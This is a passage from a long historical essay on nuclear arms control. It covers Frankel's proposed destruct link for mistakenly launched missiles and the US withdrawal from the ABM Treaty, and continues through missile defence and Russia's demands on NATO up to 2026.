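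The United States had no way to stop a missile once it had left its silo or submarine. This probably did not violate the promise to make every effort to stop a mistaken launch, since that promise did not clearly require building new equipment. A president could comply by calling Moscow and admitting that nothing more was possible. Frankel thought this made the promise hollow, because only a destruct command could stop a mistaken launch. He found no sign that the two governments had later changed the wording. He reported that many American arms-control negotiators had forgotten the requirement or paid it little attention.

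The agreement left the weapon entirely under its owner's control and gave the other country only a right to be told. But the two enemies had at least recognized that they would both want to stop some launches.

### How Frankel's system would work

Frankel called his device a destructive action link. Radars or sensors near the silos would report each launch to a control center, and the satellites used to detect Soviet launches could detect American ones too. Someone at the center with the authority to order a launch would decide whether a reported launch was legitimate. If it was not, the center would send a destruct code to a satellite, which would relay it to the missile beyond the horizon.

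The radio link would need little power. Frankel assumed that the center might need to send 50 different codes, each 32 binary digits long, and would repeat each one six times, for a total of 9,600 digits. Sending them in one minute of transmission within a ten-minute window would require a rate of only 160 digits a second. He calculated that a satellite about 36,000 kilometers up could do this with 12 watts, and that two or three such satellites would cover most flight paths. Most of the cost would come from the satellites and from altering the reentry vehicles, the shells that carry the warheads, to hold a receiver and an antenna.

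The simplest time to destroy the missile would be while its engines were still burning, as controllers do in tests. But this phase lasts only about five minutes, and finding out whether a launch was authorized could easily take longer. Frankel therefore wanted to be able to destroy the warhead as it coasted through space. By then the target country would see it on radar and would have to decide whether to fire back.

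So the system also had to prove to the target country that the danger was over. A signal that disarmed the warhead without an explosion would be cheapest, but outside observers could not tell that it had worked. An ordinary explosion would show up on radar, but the owner could stage one and leave the warhead on course. Frankel's best proof was a deliberately weak nuclear explosion near the top of the missile's arc, because satellites could detect its X-rays. The owner would also report the missile's position and path over a hotline, so that the target country knew where to look.

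A destruct command might work well for a single missile launched by accident. A government that saw 100 missiles coming would find it much harder to wait, because an attacker could also claim that the launch was an accident and promise to destroy them. The government would learn whether the promise was true only about halfway through a half-hour flight.

Cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft, would be easier to stop. The code could make the missile disarm its warhead, climb to where radar could detect it and head for an empty stretch of ocean. But cruise missiles give off too little heat for satellites to detect their launch, so each would need a small transmitter to signal that it had taken off.

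### Guessing or stealing the code

A 32-digit binary code has about 4.3 billion possible values. A computer could broadcast them all quickly, so Frankel's receiver would accept only a limited number of attempts. With 100 tries, an enemy would have about one chance in 43 million of destroying a given missile. If the enemy broadcast the same 100 guesses to 1,000 missiles, each with its own random code, the chance of destroying at least one would be about one in 43,000.

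An enemy would do better to steal the codes. The owner could limit the damage by changing them regularly and encrypting each new one before sending it. Suppose the new code is 011010, and the missile base and the control center both hold a secret key, 110110. The base compares the two numbers digit by digit, writes 1 where they match and 0 where they differ, and sends the result, 010011. An eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the code, but the center can compare the result with its own copy of the key in the same way to recover 011010.

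Frankel also proposed splitting each code among several centers. If any three of five pieces were enough to rebuild a code, a spy in one center would learn too little to use it. The owner could also lose two centers and still destroy a stray missile. Different centers could hold the codes for different groups of missiles, so no single theft would expose the whole force.

These precautions protect well against guessing and fairly well against a lone spy. But SAC reportedly feared losing all its missiles at once, and a flaw in the design of the receivers might allow that no matter how well the owner guarded the codes. *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM Force* (Borja, 2020) describes two relevant cases. In one, government testers took control of new American weapon systems with fairly simple tools, partly because of poor password management.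 In the other, a badly seated circuit card cut five launch centers in Wyoming off from their 50 missiles for almost an hour in 2010. These cases make it hard to believe a promise that nobody could ever break into Frankel's system, though neither shows that the system is vulnerable.

On the other hand, an enemy would have to be extraordinarily confident to start a war relying on stolen codes. If the codes worked on 980 of 1,000 single-warhead missiles, 20 warheads would still arrive. The enemy could not test the codes on a real missile without revealing that it had them, and the United States might change them the next day. The codes would also not affect American bombers. Stolen codes therefore seem unlikely to disarm the United States, though the loss would be enormous if they did.

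Political leaders may not accept even a small risk of espionage. McGeorge Bundy, former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, told Frankel in 1989, "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." Frankel admitted that no general principle could reduce that risk to zero.

Leaving out a destruct command fits the reasoning behind the ABM Treaty, which relied on each side's confidence in its own retaliation. A missile shield could stop only as many warheads as it had interceptors for, but an adversary who compromised a destruct system might stop nearly all of them at almost no cost. Anyone who relied on retaliation for safety had good reason to be wary of such a system, even if they badly wanted to prevent accidents.

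### The disable code

Frankel proposed guarding against stolen destruct codes with a second code that would turn the destruct mechanism off. The mechanism would stay on in peacetime and during a crisis. Once the country's leaders had irrevocably decided to fight, they could send the disable code to their missiles before or after launch. Nobody could then turn the mechanism back on by radio, so even a spy who had stolen every destruct code could not use them to destroy those missiles. Frankel suggested that top leaders keep the disable codes to themselves even if they let lower commanders launch, so that they could still destroy a missile that one of those commanders had fired through a misunderstanding.

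In Frankel's design, only the owner would hold the disable codes. This owner override works well for his only aim, which was to stop launches the owner had not intended.

A Soviet destruct code for American missiles would have worked only when the Americans were willing to let it. After an accidental launch, the Soviets would hardly have needed the code, because the Americans would have wanted to destroy the missile themselves. In a deliberate attack, the Soviets would have needed it, but the Americans would already have sent the disable code to block it. Without a disable code, the Soviets would have had real protection, but they could also have attacked first and then destroyed the missiles launched in retaliation.

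The most difficult case is a launch based on a false alarm. Both countries had plans to fire their missiles on warning, before the other side's warheads arrived. Borja describes how, in June 1980, a faulty computer chip made a screen at a SAC command post show incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews were told to start their engines before officers noticed that the numbers were changing in no sensible pattern. If the United States had launched, its leaders would have believed they were retaliating, while the Soviets would have known they had not attacked. A Soviet-held destruct code could have saved both countries, but American leaders who thought they were under attack would have wanted to disable it.

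Frankel proposed a disable code that the launching country would not share with the other side. Leaders who launched on warning could use the missiles' flight time, about 20 minutes, to find out whether the attack was real, and destroy the missiles if it was not. He thought this would make launch on warning a more believable deterrent. He acknowledged that a president might use launches to "play chicken", but thought Cold War history made this unlikely. A bigger problem is that the other country would see real missiles coming and might respond before they were destroyed.

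Leaders might also turn the mechanism off too early. Lewis and Unal (2019), in *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems*, argue that a state that doubts its missiles will work may use them before it loses them, even if its rival is bluffing about being able to interfere. They are writing about attacks that prevent a launch, whereas with Frankel's system, a government that suspected a theft could send the disable code instead of firing. That is far less dangerous, but it would leave the missiles without protection against accidents during a crisis, when Frankel expected unauthorized launches to be most likely.

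### Telling the rival without giving it a code

Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised the US government on nuclear weapons for decades, described a scheme that would give a rival somewhat more assurance. A submarine's missile would destroy itself after launch unless national authorities had sent the submarine an authorization code before launch, and the equipment would automatically report that code to Russia. The missile would therefore need no radio receiver, and an enemy would have no destruct signal to imitate.

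Under Garwin's scheme, Russia would learn of every authorized launch at once but could not stop it, and any missile launched without authorization would destroy itself. If the hardware worked as agreed, the missiles' owner could not secretly switch off the reporting. But a first strike that destroyed the national authorities or their communications could leave the submarines unable to retaliate, which is a serious weakness in a second-strike force.

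Garwin also considered ways to slow a launch down. One was to pile 20 meters of earth on each silo, with sensors to confirm every minute that nobody had disturbed it. Crews would need hours and bulldozers to clear the earth, and the other country would know that they had started. By contrast, Russia and the United States said in the 1990s that they no longer aimed their missiles at each other, but either could restore the old targets in seconds.

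The earth covering the silos would work rather like the ABM Treaty's limits on radars, making a dangerous step slow and visible without giving a rival control over anything. But the side that could clear its silos faster would have an advantage in a crisis. Garwin thought the two sides would never agree to the plan if either could count on clearing its silos first.

### Practice since 1990

A country can also try to shoot down a missile launched by accident, and in 1991 the US Senate wanted to rebuild the Grand Forks site partly for that purpose. In a letter to Congress, Garwin (1991) and the physicist Hans Bethe argued that helping the Soviets prevent such launches would be better. They pointed out that an unauthorized launch was as likely to involve all of a submarine's missiles as a single one, and that the Soviets would probably respond to a defense by improving their decoys. Garwin later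 proposed that the United States pay for postlaunch controls on Russian missiles while installing them on its own.

There is no public sign that either country did so. Borja wrote in 2020 that the United States could still launch its land-based missiles on an order of less than 200 characters, with no way to recall them. In 2024 Allen and Levin, a retired Marine general and a technology executive, reported that this had not changed. They want the Pentagon to include an abort link in Sentinel, the planned replacement for Minuteman III. They argue that modern encryption could protect a one-way link, which would work for most of the flight, until hot gas around the falling warhead blocked radio signals.

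No other nuclear state is publicly known to have adopted a system like Frankel's, but most disclose much less about their missiles than the United States does.

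## 1990 to 2002: why the United States left the treaty

The Soviet Union dissolved two years after its foreign minister admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the ABM Treaty. It was unclear which of the new states had inherited the Soviet obligations, or whether the treaty was still in force. The United States nevertheless stayed in for another ten years, and when it left, its relations with Moscow were much better than when it had signed.

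### A treaty with new parties

Five Soviet early-warning radars were now in Ukraine, Latvia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan, and the Soviet test range for interceptors was in Kazakhstan. If Russia had been the only successor, these sites would have conflicted with the treaty's rules on radar locations and on transfers to other states. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000), Russia therefore wanted other former Soviet republics to join.

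In September 1997 the United States signed a memorandum with Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine that would have made all four parties to the ABM Treaty. The four could have only one defended site between them, and could build new early-warning radars only on the edge of their combined territory. Some members of Congress opposed the memorandum because it would keep the treaty alive. Others worried that an American proposal to amend the treaty could lose by four votes to one. President Clinton argued that he did not need the Senate's consent to the memorandum, but the Senate made him promise to seek it as a condition of approving another treaty. The Senate never approved the memorandum.

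### Where a regional defense becomes a strategic one

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired dozens of short-range Scud missiles at Israel and at allied forces in Saudi Arabia, and American Patriot batteries had limited success against them. The Pentagon wanted better defenses against "theater" missiles, the kind used in regional wars. The treaty did not limit these defenses, but Article VI banned giving them the ability to stop strategic missiles, and the treaty did not define "strategic".

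The best available definition of a strategic missile was badly out of date. In 1972 the two governments had counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometers as strategic, because the submarine could sail close to its target. By the 1990s China had a land-based missile with a range of 3,500 kilometers, which the Americans considered a theater weapon. Under the old standard, the treaty would have covered a defense designed to stop that missile.

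There was no natural place to draw a new line. Missiles must fly faster to go farther. The Chinese missile reached about 5 kilometers per second, and modern strategic missiles reach at least 7. A defense that works against the slower missile will usually have some ability against the faster one. If a radar detects a warhead 500 kilometers from its target, the crew needs 20 seconds to react, and the interceptor flies at 3 kilometers per second, the interceptor has 80 seconds to reach the Chinese missile and can protect places up to 240 kilometers away. Against a strategic missile, it has about 51 seconds and can reach about 154 kilometers. The defense then covers about two-fifths of the area it covers against the Chinese missile, so it is much less effective but still useful.

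In the early 1990s, the United States proposed counting an interceptor as an ABM interceptor only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometers per second. Russia wanted to lower that threshold to 3 and also to count any interceptor that itself flew faster than 3 kilometers per second, regardless of the targets it had been tested against. It also wanted to limit how many theater defenses each side deployed and where. The Army's main new interceptor, at about 2.8 kilometers per second, would have stayed under Russia's limit on interceptor speed, but the Navy's options, at 4 or more, would have exceeded it.

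The Russians had a reasonable worry, since an interceptor can have an ability that nobody has tested. The Americans also had good reason not to let Russian fears about a hypothetical use restrict interceptors meant to defend against Iraq or North Korea. Clinton and Boris Yeltsin reached a compromise at Helsinki in March 1997, and their governments signed it that September.

| | Interceptors up to 3 km per second | Faster interceptors |
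|---|---|---|
| Fastest target allowed in tests | 5 km per second | 5 km per second |
| Longest-range target allowed in tests | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Based in space | Always counted as faster | Banned |
| Compliance with the treaty | Automatic if tests stay within the limits | Each country judges its own systems |

According to *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997), the two presidents also said that neither country had plans for land-based or air-based theater interceptors faster than 5.5 kilometers per second, or sea-based ones faster than 4.5. Either country could change its plans at any time.

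The compromise mostly restricted tests, and did not limit how many fast interceptors a country could build or where it could put them. Russia ratified it in 2000, but the Arms Control Association notes that no president sent it to the Senate, so it never took effect.

### North Korea and the vote for a national defense

In 1995 American intelligence agencies expected no new missile threat to the continental United States for 15 years. But in July 1998 a commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, concluded that North Korea or Iran could have a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to build one. It also concluded that Washington might not learn of the decision for several of those years. The next month North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan.

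Congress then passed the National Missile Defense Act of 1999 by overwhelming majorities. According to Kile's *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear arms control*, the act committed the country to deploy a defense of its territory against limited attack "as soon as is technologically possible". Article I of the treaty banned deploying such a defense.

Clinton tried to amend the treaty to allow a national missile defense. He wanted to put 100 interceptors in Alaska. The treaty allowed that many at one site, but not in Alaska and not to defend the whole country. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Alaska system would cost $23 billion to $25 billion through 2015. A larger version, with 150 more interceptors at a second site and new sensors, would cost $51 billion to $58 billion.

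American officials called the amendments modest, but Russia refused them. Kile describes a fear in Moscow that the American defense would keep growing while Russia's nuclear forces shrank for lack of money. If Russia's arsenal fell to 1,500 warheads and 150 of them survived an American first strike, 100 interceptors that never missed would leave Russia 50 warheads to retaliate with, and 250 would leave it none. Real interceptors would often miss, but Russian planners could not be sure how often. In September 2000, Clinton left the decision on deployment to the next president.

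### From the May speech to the December notice

George W. Bush had said during his campaign that he would propose amendments to Russia and leave the treaty if Russia rejected them. Robert Joseph, who worked on the issue on Bush's National Security Council staff, wrote in The Washington Times (2012) that in his first month in office, Bush signed guidance that made defense against small missile attacks central to American security policy. New talking points no longer included the claim that the treaty was the cornerstone of strategy.

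Bush presented the policy in a speech at the National Defense University on 1 May 2001. *U.S. Withdrawal from the Antiballistic Missile Treaty* (Rusten, 2010), a case study published by the university, describes Bush's priority as moving "full steam ahead" on a wide range of missile defenses, which in all likelihood meant leaving the treaty. Withdrawal was therefore already probable before Bush met Vladimir Putin, and more than four months before the attacks of September 11.

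The records of Bush and Putin's conversations became public recently, after a lawsuit described by the National Security Archive (2025). In the White House record of their first meeting, in Slovenia on 16 June 2001, Putin asked what the treaty prevented the Americans from doing and suggested that specialists look into it. Bush replied that the treaty "codifies hostility, not stability". He added that it banned intercepting missiles at launch, an idea Putin had raised. Putin said he had visited North Korea because the United States was using North Korea's missile program as an excuse to abandon the treaty.

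Talks between officials that summer achieved little. The Russians complained that the Americans would not describe the defense they planned, and that the American "new framework" seemed to consist mainly of both countries leaving the treaty. The Americans suspected the Russians of stalling until Congress or the public lost patience with missile defense. In August Bush said he would withdraw "at a time convenient to America".

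Senate Democrats had added a provision to the defense bill barring tests that would violate the treaty unless Congress approved them. They dropped it after September 11 to show unity. Russia was also becoming more flexible. Its defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, said in September that Russia could accept changes to the treaty that kept the ban on a nationwide missile defense.

Putin went further when he met Bush in Shanghai on 21 October. According to the White House record, he said that under Clinton the Russians would not have changed "a single comma", but now some changes were possible. He was ready to replace the treaty with a new one, which he called a Bush-Putin treaty, and suggested that the Americans keep testing under the existing one for four or five years in the meantime. But he said that if Bush preferred to withdraw, "we will not pose problems". This gave away much of his bargaining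 power, since Bush now knew that withdrawing would do little harm to relations with Russia.

On 8 November 2001 Bush gave Putin two options by telephone. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (2001), he offered to stay in the treaty "for a period of time" if Russia agreed that the United States could test without restrictions, and said he would withdraw otherwise. Putin said he would think about it. The first option required Russia's consent, although Meduza's *We speak of our friendship* (2026) describes it as testing in violation of the treaty.

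The talks broke down over testing that month. Russia would not agree to unrestricted tests and wanted to discuss the American program test by test. The administration refused because it thought this would give Moscow a veto. On 13 December Bush gave formal notice. The notice, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cites the spread of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles to states and other groups, some of which had recently shown they were prepared to attack the United States. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

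### Putin's response

Putin called the decision a mistake but told Russians on television that it did not threaten them, because their missiles could get through any defense. Ivanov said it would be "senseless" to waste money on an arms race against an American defense that he considered a myth. Russian officials had warned that withdrawal could bring down more than 30 other agreements, but Boese reported in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* that Russia had not yet announced that it was leaving any of them.

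Russia abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. The Russian parliament had approved the treaty in April 2000 on condition that the United States stay in the ABM Treaty. On 14 June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. The treaty had never entered into force, so Russia could abandon it without rebuilding anything or breaking any rule. But the United States lost the prospect of a ban on the missiles best suited to a first strike.

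Putin did get a new treaty on offensive weapons. On 24 May 2002 he and Bush agreed that each country would reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. Russia's arsenal was going to shrink anyway, so an American promise to make cuts too benefited Russia. Kile adds that Putin wanted economic ties with the West and more influence in NATO, and there was little he could have done to stop the American program.

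Others in Moscow were angrier. The Russian analyst Alexander Golts said that Russians had lost their last chance to pretend they were equal to the Americans.

### The case for leaving and the case against

The best reason for changing the treaty was the threat from third countries. Moscow had accepted the same limits on missile defense in 1972, but North Korea was not a party to the treaty, so the United States got nothing from North Korea in return for remaining undefended against it.

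The threat of retaliation might still deter North Korea, but Rumsfeld, now Bush's defense secretary, argued that some leaders might not respond to such threats. His deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, made an argument that did not depend on leaders being irrational. A country with a few long-range missiles might start a regional war because it expected the missiles to keep the United States out. An American president might hesitate to defend South Korea if doing so put Los Angeles at risk, and even an unreliable missile defense could make North Korea less confident of that hesitation.

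But this is an argument for a small defense, which Clinton had tried to get by amending the treaty. Bush's officials wanted something broader, with several layers of interceptors on land, at sea and perhaps in space. An amendment allowing 100 interceptors in Alaska would have left most of these banned, and each new idea might have required another negotiation. The treaty also constrained testing. In October 2001 Rumsfeld postponed three tracking tests that would have violated it.

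Bush also argued that the United States and Russia were no longer enemies and should not base their relationship on the ability to destroy each other. This matched the mood in 2001, but both countries still had thousands of nuclear weapons. Keeping the limits would do little harm to their relationship while they remained friends, and both might want the limits back if they fell out again.

Critics also doubted that withdrawal was urgent. Senators Carl Levin and Joseph Biden said the treaty did not yet block any test the program needed. They pointed out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a long-range missile attack the least likely threat to the country. The Pentagon's own testing office had concluded in August 2000 that the technology was too immature for anyone to predict when it would be ready. Interceptors hit their targets in both of the main tests in 2001, but the mock warheads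 carried radio beacons that helped guide the interceptors. The attacks of September 11 did little to strengthen the case for withdrawal, since the hijackers used airliners. Christol notes in *International Agreements of Unlimited Duration* that the Clinton administration had not cited terrorism as a reason for its own missile defense plan.

The most serious criticism is that Bush never tried to save the treaty. The Arms Control Association says that his administration never proposed amendments, despite his campaign promise to do so. Putin complained that the Americans would discuss only withdrawing jointly. Rumsfeld said the administration had made a number of proposals, but conceded that it had spent "the better part of the year" looking for a way for both countries to withdraw together.

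The telephone call of 8 November complicates this a little, because Bush offered to stay in the treaty for a while. But unrestricted testing would have suspended most of Article V, and he promised nothing about what would happen afterward, so his offer was closer to a delayed exit than to an amendment. Putin's offer in Shanghai was also vague, and it is unclear whether he would have accepted even a small defense of the whole United States. Neither leader seems to have found out what the other would have settled for.

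### Three explanations

Joseph thinks the United States should never have accepted vulnerability. He writes that the Soviet Union began its most ambitious nuclear expansion after the treaty, although the theory behind the treaty predicted restraint. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) quotes a senior Soviet military official who thought the treaty had allowed the Soviet Union a considerably larger offensive arsenal than it would otherwise have had. It also quotes an analyst who says the treaty spared the Soviets an expensive race in a field where the Americans were ahead, so they could spend more on missiles.

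This is a problem for McNamara's theory, but it does not show that signing the treaty was irrational. Signing would have been irrational only if the United States had a better option, and in 1972 its alternative was a defense that Congress would not fund and that could not have stopped a large Soviet attack. Joseph replies that the treaty kept defenses from becoming effective. Joseph's case would be much stronger if Soviet planning documents showed that an American defense would have taken money away from Soviet missiles rather than prompted the Soviets to build more.

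Bush said that the treaty had made sense in 1972 but that the conditions for it had passed. His remark to Putin in Shanghai that Russia would still be able to "overwhelm us offensively" supports this explanation. He was giving up the legal promise, but the United States would remain vulnerable to Russia. He wanted protection only from countries with a few missiles, as McNamara had wanted protection from China in 1967.

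The timing fits Bush's explanation less well. If the end of the Cold War had removed the reason for the treaty, the United States should have wanted to leave in 1992, but Clinton defended the treaty for eight years. If the United States left because of North Korea, amending the treaty might have been enough. Bush's explanation would be more convincing if internal records showed that his advisers had worked out what an amended treaty could allow and found it inadequate against North Korea.

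A third explanation is that the bargain still worked and that American politics and Russian weakness ended it. Many Republicans wanted to leave well before the Rumsfeld Commission reported. In *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, a speaker recalls that a study group at the foundation recommended overturning the treaty in 1995. That year 13 Republican senators told Clinton that a Cold War treaty should not be the cornerstone of American security. Clinton and Bush faced nearly the same foreign threats, but Clinton tried to amend the treaty and Bush left it. Bush could also leave with few consequences, because Russia could not afford to respond as the Soviet Union might have in 1972.

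Party politics can't explain everything, since both parties voted for the 1999 act. The best evidence would show whether Russia would have accepted a small national defense in return for keeping the other limits. If so, the United States left a treaty it could have amended. If not, the treaty did block any defense against North Korea.

The available evidence suggests that new missile threats led most of Washington to want some national defense, and that Republican politics and Russian weakness led Bush to leave the treaty instead of pressing for an amendment. Joseph's view has less support, because it depends on a defense that nobody knew how to build in 1972. The role of Russian weakness is worrying for anyone using the treaty as a precedent, because a state may keep a promise to remain exposed to missile attack only while its rival can deter it from breaking that promise.

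### How much a promise with an exit was worth

The United States left legally, under Article XV. Biden doubted that the threats Bush cited met the article's "supreme interests" standard, but he admitted that a "nice legal argument" would probably not stop the president. Christol adds that the United States had said in 1972 that failure to agree on further limits on strategic arms within five years would be grounds for withdrawal. The five years passed without such an agreement, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

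In practice, leaving was hard. Joseph complains that Reagan and the first President Bush both wanted relief from the treaty, but that allies, members of Congress, diplomats and eventually the Joint Chiefs resisted. His complaint is also evidence that the promise constrained American policy. The treaty lasted 30 years, including some of the most hostile years of the Cold War, even though either side could have withdrawn by giving written notice.

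The notice period also worked roughly as the negotiators had intended. The Pentagon planned to finish a new test site in Alaska by the end of 2004, with five interceptor silos that could be used in an emergency. Russia therefore had about three years after the notice to add decoys or warheads before the United States would have even a rudimentary defense. Six months' notice would protect a rival much less if the halt were a command in a drone's software, because the owner might be able to delete it in an afternoon without the rival noticing.

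## 2002 to 2026: missile defence without a treaty

After June 2002, no treaty barred the United States from defending its whole territory against missiles. By 2026 it had 44 interceptors for this purpose, fewer than half the number the ABM Treaty had allowed at a single site. Russia could still destroy the United States, but it no longer had an American promise to remain vulnerable to a Russian attack.

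### Forty-four interceptors

The system is called Ground-based Midcourse Defense. Satellites detect a launch, and radars follow the warhead after the missile's engines burn out. An interceptor then carries a "kill vehicle" into space, where the vehicle has to pick out the warhead and ram it. The Spartan interceptor of the 1960s could miss by some distance and still destroy a warhead because it carried a nuclear bomb.

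In a 2022 history of the system, Sankaran and Fetter, two scholars of missile defense, blame many of its troubles on the Bush administration's hurry. The Pentagon deployed the first kill vehicle in 2004, three years before its first flight test, and deployed the second more than five years before that vehicle's first flight test. In 2014 the Pentagon's head of acquisition complained of "bad engineering" and a rush to get something out. The Pentagon began work on a better kill vehicle that year with a careful testing plan. When North Korea tested long-range missiles in 2017, the Pentagon cut the number of tests to save time, and in 2019 it canceled the project because of serious design flaws.

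The interceptors have hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). Each test costs $200 million to $300 million. Only two of the tests used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and as of 2021 none had included complex decoys. In every successful test, the planners had picked a time when the sun would light up the target against a dark background. The Pentagon's testing office still says the system can stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

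If each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of hitting and misses are independent, four interceptors fired at one warhead will stop it about 96 percent of the time. The 44 interceptors could then engage 11 warheads, with about a 63 percent chance of stopping them all. That would be a real benefit against North Korea. But a shared design flaw could make all four interceptors miss together, and each convincing decoy would use up four more.

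The government estimated in 2013 that the system would cost about $41 billion through 2017. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) puts American spending on all missile defense at more than $500 billion over seven decades, in 2025 dollars. Lamb and Grego, both physicists, led the American Physical Society's study.

The Pentagon plans to add about 20 interceptors of a new type from 2028, at an estimated cost of $18 billion. In 2024 the GAO, Congress's spending watchdog, found that the Missile Defense Agency had not dealt with significant risks in the design. *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the new interceptor passed two important tests in the summer of 2026, after motor problems had delayed it by 18 months.

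These years partly test Robert Joseph's claim that the treaty had kept defenses from becoming effective. The treaty has been gone for 24 years, and the problem of decoys, which defeated Nike-Zeus, is still unsolved. This suggests that physics and engineering held missile defense back more than the treaty did. A defender of Joseph could reply that for most of this time nobody tried to build a larger defense. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) notes that the United States limited the number of interceptors because it meant them for countries like North Korea. That purpose explains why there are only 44 interceptors, but not why they miss so often.

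### Vulnerable without a promise

If the United States fired all 44 interceptors at separate Russian warheads and they performed as they have in tests, they would stop about 24. New START, the 2010 treaty on offensive weapons, allowed Russia to deploy 1,550 warheads. The United States was therefore about as vulnerable to Russia after 2002 as before.

For most of this period, Washington seemed content to rely on deterrence against Russian and Chinese long-range missiles. The Trump administration's 2019 missile-defense review stated this policy, and a defense law for 2020 had similar wording. But Congress was inconsistent. In 2016 it had struck the word "limited" from its description of the attacks that American defenses should be able to meet, which made it legal to pursue defenses against larger attacks.

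Russian officials never trusted this restraint. Sankaran and Fetter report that Russian negotiators had calculated in the 1990s that, in the worst case, American precision weapons might destroy 90 percent of Russia's retaliatory forces. The Russians also expected that the United States could expand a limited defense quickly once the radars and command systems were in place. The treaty's rules against that no longer applied, and the Bush administration did not try to replace them. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the Senate in July 2002 that Russia was free to do "whatever you think you have to do for your security."

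### Russia asks for a say

Between 2010 and 2013, Russia asked NATO for partial control over a missile defence system in Europe. This is the closest any government has publicly come to considering whether a rival should have a say over its weapons.

Bush had planned to put ten interceptors in Poland to guard against Iran. In 2009 Barack Obama replaced that plan with smaller interceptors on ships and at sites in Romania and Poland, to be improved in four phases. The Russians worried most about the last phase, which would have added an interceptor with some ability to stop intercontinental missiles. Relations were otherwise fairly good. The United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010, and that November NATO leaders invited Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, to their summit in Lisbon and proposed working together on missile defence.

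Medvedev suggested that Russia and NATO divide missile defence by sector. Russia would shoot down missiles that crossed its sector on the way to NATO countries, and NATO would shoot down missiles that crossed its own sector on the way to Russia. Neither side would then need interceptors that could reach over the other's territory, where they might also shoot down the other's missiles. But some NATO members near Russia would have depended on Russian crews to defend their cities.

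Russian officials also wanted a say in the decision to fire. In April 2011 Sergei Ivanov, by then a deputy prime minister, said that Russia should be an equal partner and that its officers should have to agree before anyone launched an interceptor, wherever it was based. American newspapers called this a Russian finger on the red button. Republican senators wrote to Obama to demand that he refuse.

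NATO refused. Its secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, wanted two separate systems that exchanged information, and argued that the alliance could not hand the defense of its members to an outside country. NATO offered joint centers where officers from both sides would share radar data and plan together, but each side would control its own interceptors.

A practical objection to joint control was that it left little time to respond. A missile from Iran would reach central Europe in roughly 15 minutes, and a crew would have to fire an interceptor well before it landed. If a Russian officer hesitated, or had orders to hesitate, the missile could destroy a city. NATO would therefore have had to trust Russia to act promptly during an attack.

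Russia then concentrated on a different demand, a legally binding guarantee that the defense would not be aimed at its strategic missiles. It wanted the guarantee to include technical limits it could check, such as caps on the number and speed of interceptors and restrictions on their location. That was much closer to the ABM Treaty, since it would have restricted the equipment without giving Russia any control over it. The Obama administration offered a political statement instead. The Senate had approved New START on the understanding that it put no such limits on missile defense, and would almost certainly have rejected a treaty that did.

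In November 2011 Medvedev threatened to station short-range missiles in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory next to Poland, and to leave New START. In March 2013 the United States canceled the fourth phase, citing cost and technical delays, and used some of the money for 14 more interceptors in Alaska. The cancellation removed the interceptor that the Russians had complained about most, but Russia said it still wanted a legal guarantee. In October Putin, who was president again, closed the office for missile-defense cooperation with NATO. NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea.

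NATO's refusal to let Russian officers block a launch is fairly strong evidence against expecting governments to accept a halt that a rival can trigger. NATO refused even though the interceptors were few, it did not need them to deter Russia, and relations were better than they had been for most of the Cold War or have been since. It had reasons that would not apply everywhere, such as a duty to its 28 members, some of which had been under Soviet rule. It also thought Russia's fear was groundless, so it saw little to gain by easing that fear. Two countries that both feared a flash war would have more reason to compromise.

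The United States was willing to cancel the fourth phase unilaterally, but not to promise never to build the weapon, which frightened Russia. Russia gave little credit for a decision that the next president could reverse.

### Did the withdrawal cause Russia's new weapons?

In 2001 Putin told Russians that the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty did not threaten them. But in March 2018 he presented several new nuclear weapons to the Russian parliament and said that they were a response to the withdrawal. The weapons included a heavy missile called Sarmat, a glider that maneuvers at great speed on its way to the target, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone.

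Lamb and Grego (2026) largely accept Putin's account in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*. They write that the withdrawal and the interceptors that followed gave Russia and China a powerful incentive to speed up work on weapons that can evade or penetrate defenses. They think the interceptors' poor performance matters little, because rivals respond to what a defense might become.

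Most of the weapons on Putin's list seem useful only for getting around a missile defence. For example, an ordinary missile is a cheaper and more reliable way to destroy an undefended city than a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

But the dates fit less well, because Russian work on the glider goes back to a Soviet project of the 1980s meant to get past Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. The Soviets started that project while the treaty was in force, which suggests that missile defence caused it and the American withdrawal did not. Sarmat replaces an old Soviet missile built in Ukraine, and Russia would have needed a successor in any case. Sankaran and Fetter add that parts of Russia's arms industry exaggerate the American threat, which helps justify their budgets. Putin also gave his speech less than three weeks before an election, so he had an obvious reason to present the weapons as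 a defiant answer to Washington.

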